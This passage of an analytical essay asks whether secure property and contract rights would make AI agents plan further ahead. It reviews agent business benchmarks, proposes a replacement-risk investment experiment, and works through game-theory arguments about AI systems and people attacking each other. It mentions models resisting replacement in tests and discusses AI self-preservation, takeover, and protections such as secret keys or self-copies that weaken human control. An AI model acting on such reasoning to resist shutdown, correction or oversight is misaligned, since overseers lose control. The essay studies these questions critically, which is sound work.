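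- In Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026), in *CoffeeBench*, six agents run farms, roasters and retailers that trade with one another for 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, with GPT-6 Astra close behind.
- Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-Bench*, had agents manage a start-up for 500 simulated days. Most leading models struggled to finish without going bankrupt, though the strongest wrote programs to forecast their cash.
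- He, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *YC-Bench*, gave 12 models $200,000 and a simulated year, with three runs each. Only three models consistently ended with more than they started with.
- In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), eleven models managed a company's finances for 132 simulated months, and only 16% of runs survived to the end.

These simulations compare models rather than levels of risk, and agents mostly lose money through their own mistakes. YC-Bench comes closest to simulating expropriation because some of its clients are hostile. Its code is public, so other researchers could make the clients more hostile and see whether agents invest less. The many bankruptcies would make the results harder to interpret, since an agent that can't run a business safely may invest badly at any level of risk.

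### Copied economics

Even an agent that built less as the risk rose might not be responding to the risk. Hadfield and Koh point out that language models learn from economics textbooks, articles and accounts of how people behave. This may be why the models sometimes act like the people in textbooks. A model trained on text saying that farmers with insecure land rights plant fewer trees could give the same answer without weighing the risk.

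In one conversation in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), the model chose a slightly smaller sum in one week over 20 cents in four weeks, until the earlier sum fell to 16 cents. When the researchers asked why it had switched, its answer described the trade-off and added that people often show hyperbolic discounting. It is hard to tell whether the model was discounting or repeating text about discounting from its training data.

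The difference matters for predicting what agents will do elsewhere. A model that weighs the risk should react to it even in unfamiliar settings, while one that repeats a lesson may do so only where the situation resembles the text. It may also apply the lesson where it is wrong, for example where building makes a claim safer. Hadfield and Koh also warn that there is too little evidence about current models, and that findings about them may not hold for later ones.

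### An experiment that would test the argument

In tests, some models have resisted being replaced, but resistance doesn't measure investment. A direct test would give the same agent the same project several times and change only the risk of replacement.

For example, an agent could have 20 rounds to make as much progress as possible on a research task, with ten credits to spend in each round. A credit spent on searching yields one unit of progress at once, which nobody can take away. A credit spent on tools yields 0.15 units in every later round until the agent loses the tools. At the end of each round, there is a known probability p that it loses all of them. With n rounds left after the current one, a credit spent on tools is worth

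0.15 × [(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)ⁿ].

The agent should build whenever this is more than 1.

| Chance of losing the tools each round | Rounds in which building is better |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 to 13 |
| 5% | 1 to 11 |
| 10% | 1 to 7 |
| 20% | None |

The first row tests whether the agent is competent. If an agent doesn't build when its tools are safe, its failure to build when they are at risk reveals little. The other rows give precise predictions, so researchers could distinguish an agent that weighs the risk from one that reacts to it without weighing it.

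Another version would keep the 20% risk, but instead of destroying the tools, the researchers would replace the agent with a successor that has the same goal and inherits them. If the agent cares about the research, it should build in rounds 1 to 13, as though there were no risk. If it cares only about progress it makes itself, it should not build at all. Comparing these results with a version in which the successor has a different goal would show whether the agent cares who inherits the tools.

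Researchers could check whether an agent is copying what it has read by raising the yield of tools from 0.15 to 0.3. Building would then be worthwhile in the early rounds even at a 20% risk, so an agent that still refused might be repeating the lesson that insecurity discourages investment. Researchers could also run the test with and without words such as "theft" and "property", or invent rules that a model is less likely to have read about. *Law in Silico* (2025) allows for invented rules in its simulated legal system.

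Each version would need many runs. With five games per setting, Borah could not distinguish some large differences from chance, including an average drop of almost five rounds in how long o3's pool lasted.

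## Would secure rights make AI agents plan further ahead?

If AI agents neglect long-term investments because they may lose their holdings, a law that let them keep what they earn should lead them to consider the longer term. Several writers have proposed such laws, mostly to prevent violence between people and AI systems. The proposals tend to conflate the claim that secure rights would make AI agents plan further ahead with the claim that people would benefit if they did. The second claim does not follow from the first, because an agent that plans over decades may plan to stop relying on people.

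### Why each side might attack first

Salib and Goldstein make the most detailed case. They consider AI systems that can carry out long plans, want somewhat different things from their owners, and have some chance, but no certainty, of defeating people. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Salib explains the intuition that how such systems treat people will depend partly on how people treat them.

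An AI system is its developer's property, so the developer may switch it off or retrain it if their goals differ, and the police and courts would back that decision. The developer gets the full benefit, but everyone shares the risk that the system will fight back. A system that expects this has a reason to act before the developer does.

Salib and Goldstein model people as one player and AI systems as another. Each side can attack or leave the other alone. For people, attacking means shutting the systems down, retraining them or controlling them completely. For AI systems, it means anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. Each cell of the table gives the AI systems' payoff first and people's second. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

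| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the games in the experiments with language models. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so each ends up with 1,000 when each could have had 3,000. Threatening the AI systems with punishment doesn't help, because a system that already expects to be shut down has nothing more to lose.

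This result depends on the attacker having an advantage and the winner taking most of what is left. Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions would produce a different game, such as one in which each side attacks only if it expects the other to. They chose this game partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### A right not to be shut down

Suppose the law stopped people from deleting an AI system or changing its goals, but still let its owner keep it working full time on the owner's projects. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the exploited system gets 1,500 from obeying and 1,000 from fighting. If it obeys, people get 3,500 from exploiting it and 3,000 from leaving it alone. So nobody attacks, but the peace depends on people continuing to exploit the system. If they left it alone, it would get 3,000 from peace and 5,000 from attacking.

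The arrangement is also fragile. The right moves part of the people's payoff to the AI system. The system needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to divide. In the original table they have 5,000. If slightly higher costs reduced the attacker's payoff from a one-sided attack to 3,999, no division would satisfy both.

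The larger problem is that the promise isn't credible. People give up whatever the right gives to AI systems, so they always have a reason to take it back, and the systems can predict this. That reason is stronger if AI systems are growing more powerful, since people may prefer to fight while they can still win. A mining company has the same problem with a government's promise once the company has dug the mine, because the government can then gain by seizing it.

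A right to keep running would also do little to encourage investment, because the agent's owner could still take whatever the agent built or saved.

### How trade changes the payoffs

Contract rights are different because both sides gain from a trade. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system that designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. They value a completed trade at 3 for each side, compared with 1 if nobody trades. Today neither side could rely on the other to deliver, but if courts awarded damages for breach of contract, both would do better by keeping the bargain.

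People and AI systems could not rely on a contract never to attack each other, because the winner of a war would control the courts. But courts can enforce a contract for one vaccine, and then another for the next. Each trade also leaves both sides able to trade again, whereas an attack ends the trading.

Contract rights depend on two others. Without property rights, the owner could take the computing time as soon as the system had earned it. Without the right to sue for deliberate harm (part of tort law), people could force the system to accept their terms by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Portugal, where the Inquisition seized its victims' assets and used them to pursue more victims. Foreign merchants could not recover loans to merchants it had imprisoned, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant.

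An attack pays 5,000 once and a trade pays 3 each time, so trade is worth more after 1,667 trades. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But that holds only for a patient agent. If a payoff one trade later is worth d times as much as the same payoff now, trading forever is worth

3 / (1 − d).

This is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. In the loss-risk formula, that means the discount rate and the loss risk must add up to less than 0.06% per trade.

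| How often the two sides trade | Highest yearly discount rate plus loss risk at which peace pays |
| --- | --- |
| Once a month | 0.7% |
| Once a week | 3.1% |
| Once a day | 22% |

Different payoffs would change the limit but not remove it. Trade keeps the peace only with agents that already care about the distant future and expect their rights to last. Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore can't show that rights would make short-sighted agents plan further ahead.

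In their model, an attacker also ends up with 5,000 in total, no matter how many trades came before. A real attacker would probably keep what it had already earned, so peace would last only if the remaining trades were always worth more than an attack. If an AI system knew that it would be retired after another thousand trades, together worth 3,000, it would do better to attack. People who foresaw this would want to attack even earlier. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace requires the trading to have no fixed end.

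Even with plenty of trade ahead, a side that expects the other to attack should attack. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, keeping the peace is better only if the chance that the other side attacks is below 50%. If it is worth 10,000, that chance can be as high as 83%. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights could help keep the peace even if it changed nobody's payoffs, because it would show AI systems what people intend.

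They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the argument more plausible, but neither case involved a group that could switch the other off.

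### The fear of being next

Salib and Goldstein's argument works only if AI systems want something from people. Guive Assadi drops this requirement in *The case for AI property rights*. He argues that AI systems with property would have a stake in the security of everyone's property. If they took what people own, all other owners would worry about being next and would have less reason to work and invest.

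In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi points out that the other 49 states could amend the Constitution and divide Alaska's property, worth about a trillion dollars, among themselves. They don't, partly because each of them could be next. He also describes Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the confiscations cannot explain the whole collapse.

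Filan objects that AI systems might not see taking people's property as a precedent. If people no longer did any useful work, the systems could take what people owned and still respect the property of everyone who was useful. Assadi replies that each generation of AI systems will expect newer ones to make it obsolete. Once obsolete, it will have savings but no useful work to offer, like people, so it should not want a rule that those who do no useful work lose their property.

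An AI agent that expects to be replaced has a reason to spend before its successor arrives if its property rights are insecure. If they are secure, it instead has a reason to defend the rules that will protect its savings after it is replaced.

Filan's harder question is about animals, since people kill pigs without worrying that stronger beings will treat people the same way. Assadi answers that pigs can't understand a trade or respect anyone's rights in return, and that most people have never thought about how AI systems might treat them. AI systems, by contrast, would know that stronger ones were coming. He also points out that Amazon does not seize the stock of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though the man could not understand most of what Amazon does.

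History offers some support for both views. When the Inquisition seized merchants' property in Portugal, other merchants took it as a warning. But when Henry VIII seized the monasteries' land, other English landowners kept their own, and many bought the seized land from him. Seizures need not frighten other owners if the victims clearly belong to a separate group, and AI systems might see humans as such a group.

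AI companies might also have less reason to build a system that can keep its wages. Filan has suggested that a law letting systems do so could amount to a hidden pause on AI development. Assadi, whose employer sells training environments to AI companies, replies that a company could train its systems to hand over most of their wages willingly, or could own a share of what they earn. Filan points out that a company able to train systems to give up their wages could probably also train them to be harmless, in which case property rights would add little safety. Assadi sees the rights as insurance, because he expects the first systems to be fairly easy to align with human goals but thinks later generations' values may drift.

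### Paying AI systems to cooperate

Some AI safety researchers have proposed a smaller step that would not require a new law. A company could pay an AI system for admitting that it has goals its developers didn't intend, or for honest work on making later systems safe. The offer would suit a system that is too weak to take over and expects to be replaced by a stronger successor with different goals, since it would have little to gain by waiting. The money could go to a foundation that pursues the system's aims, as long as they harm nobody.

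An AI system with modest wants would cost little to pay. One that always wanted more might demand a large share of all future resources, and might still prefer to risk a takeover attempt if it were strong enough.

Admitting to unwanted goals is risky for the system. After it does, the company could retrain it and refuse to pay, and the system might not remember the conversation. The company could promise to pay for the admission itself, whatever happened next, but then a harmless system would have a reason to confess falsely. The company could deal with this by paying more for admissions backed by evidence. Alternatively, it could promise to reward any system later found to have passed up chances to cause harm, so that the system would not have to reveal anything now.

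The company could make these promises more believable by giving the money to the foundation in advance, with no way to take it back. It could also let outsiders judge whether the system had done its part, and build a record by paying promptly on small deals. The system would have to know about the deal, so the company could include documents describing it in the training data.

Some versions of the arrangement would hold back most of the money for years, until people could safely judge whether the AI system had cooperated. Suppose the system thinks there is a 10% chance each year that the arrangement will collapse. A payment due in ten years is then worth about 35% as much to it as the same payment today, so the company would have to offer almost three times as much to match an immediate payment. Paying part of the money early would be cheaper, and would suit a system that was impatient or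 distrustful.

### Can people keep such a promise?

A company can put money out of its own reach, but a legislature that grants rights to AI systems can later repeal those rights. Salib and Goldstein reply that changing the law is slow, that judges and police mostly follow existing law in the meantime, and that people would not want to lose the gains from trade. They favor granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak. People could then take everything the systems produced, so letting the systems keep part of it would be a sacrifice and therefore a believable sign of good intentions.

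They also think it would not be dangerous to grant rights too soon, because people would unite to withdraw the rights if an AI system did something frightening. The possibility of withdrawal reassures people, but it makes the promise of rights less credible to AI systems. An agent that had traded honestly for years could lose its savings because of an attack by agents it had nothing to do with, like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026. If the agent put the yearly chance of this at 5%, that alone would exceed the 3.1% limit for weekly trade in the table above.

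Oil companies and governments had no court to enforce their deals, so they started small and let the payments grow. People and AI systems might build trust in the same way. But a government that seized an oil field usually lost later investment from the company, while an AI system could not withhold anything from people who had shut it down.

Evidence from land reform also suggests that AI agents' rights would need effective enforcement. Formal titles changed little in Madagascar, where the state enforced them weakly, while barbed wire helped American farmers because it kept cattle out without anyone going to court. Unlike a farmer who loses her field, an agent cannot sue once its developer has switched it off, so it would need a trustee or another person with the power and a reason to act for it.

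A property right might also leave the largest risks untouched. Suppose the research agent, choosing between a search tonight worth 100 and building a tool that yields 10 a month, faces a 20% monthly risk of losing the tool. Half of that risk comes from its owner taking the tool back, and half from retraining that would turn the agent to other goals. The tool is worth 40, so the agent runs the search. A perfectly enforced property right would cut the risk to 10% and raise the tool's value to 90, which is still less than the search. The agent would build the tool only if the law also limited its retraining, and people would then find it harder to correct an agent with dangerous goals.

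An AI agent's closest equivalent to a farmer's barbed wire is a secret key that only it knows, or copies of itself on many computers. These protect it from thieves but also make it harder for people to stop it when they need to. The measures most likely to make an agent plan further ahead are therefore also among those that most weaken human control.

### When AI systems no longer need people

The peace Salib and Goldstein describe lasts only as long as both sides have something to trade. They argue from comparative advantage that people could still have work to sell even if AI systems did every job better, as many expect they soon will. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might be able to do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do them, even though the accountant takes an hour. In the same way, an AI system might pay people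 to look after its computers, even if it could do the work better, because it had more valuable things to do.

This depends on which resource limits the system. People don't need advanced chips to live, so a system short of chips would gain by hiring people. But people do need energy, and a system short of energy might do better to take theirs. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails in that case.

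It also fails against a system so strong that fighting costs it almost nothing. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40%, so both should prefer a peaceful division that gave them more. If the AI systems' chance of winning rose to 95%, they could expect 76% from a war and people only 4%. Peace would still be possible, but people's share would be between 4% and 24%.

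Strong AI systems might also agree among themselves to rewrite the rules and leave people out. Assadi answers that weaker systems would see the danger to themselves and refuse to work for the same pay. Whether this would deter the strong systems depends on how patient they are. Suppose taking people's property were worth 100 to a strong system, and the weaker systems responded by charging it an extra 10 a year from then on. At a discount rate of 5%, the extra charges would have a present value of 200, so the strong system would leave people alone. At 15%, they would have a present value of only about 67, so it would go ahead.

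Filan adds that strong systems could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers, which no human conqueror can do. Assadi replies that computers are easier to break than land, so the weaker systems could threaten to destroy their own computers. Both agree that it is unclear how easy this would be once owners were defending very valuable computers.

### Would longer horizons be good for people?

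An agent with secure savings has something to lose, so courts can punish it without shutting it down. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI system with legal rights also has less to gain from deceiving people. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* presents property and contract rights as the groundwork for economic growth that could be as dramatic as a new Industrial Revolution. People would not necessarily get much of that growth.

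A patient agent with secure property also accumulates more of it. One reader of Salib and Goldstein asked online whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. If they started with 1% of all wealth, earned 10% a year and reinvested all of it while everyone else's wealth grew by 3% a year, they would own half of all wealth after about 70 years without stealing anything. If they earned 30%, it would take about 20 years. People who owned shares in the same businesses would earn the same returns, so the outcome would depend partly on how many people owned them. Salib and Goldstein replied that human work may stay valuable, which explains why trade might continue but not who would own most of the wealth.

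Salib and Goldstein are more concerned that AI systems could use their wealth to become too powerful to need peace. People might then face a war they were certain to lose, when they could have won an earlier one. Salib and Goldstein still expect the rights to do more good than harm, because conflict is practically certain without them in their model, so rights can at worst delay it. But that near-certainty comes from the payoffs they chose. If the chance of conflict without rights were 10%, rights that led to a 15% chance of a later and deadlier conflict would make people less safe.

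To reduce this danger, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they might have to give regulators copies of their weights. They would also have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. The penalty for breaking a rule would depend on how much the breach helped the system gain power, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

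Under these limits, an agent's savings would be more secure than the agent itself, so it would still have little reason to invest in a goal that its successors might abandon.
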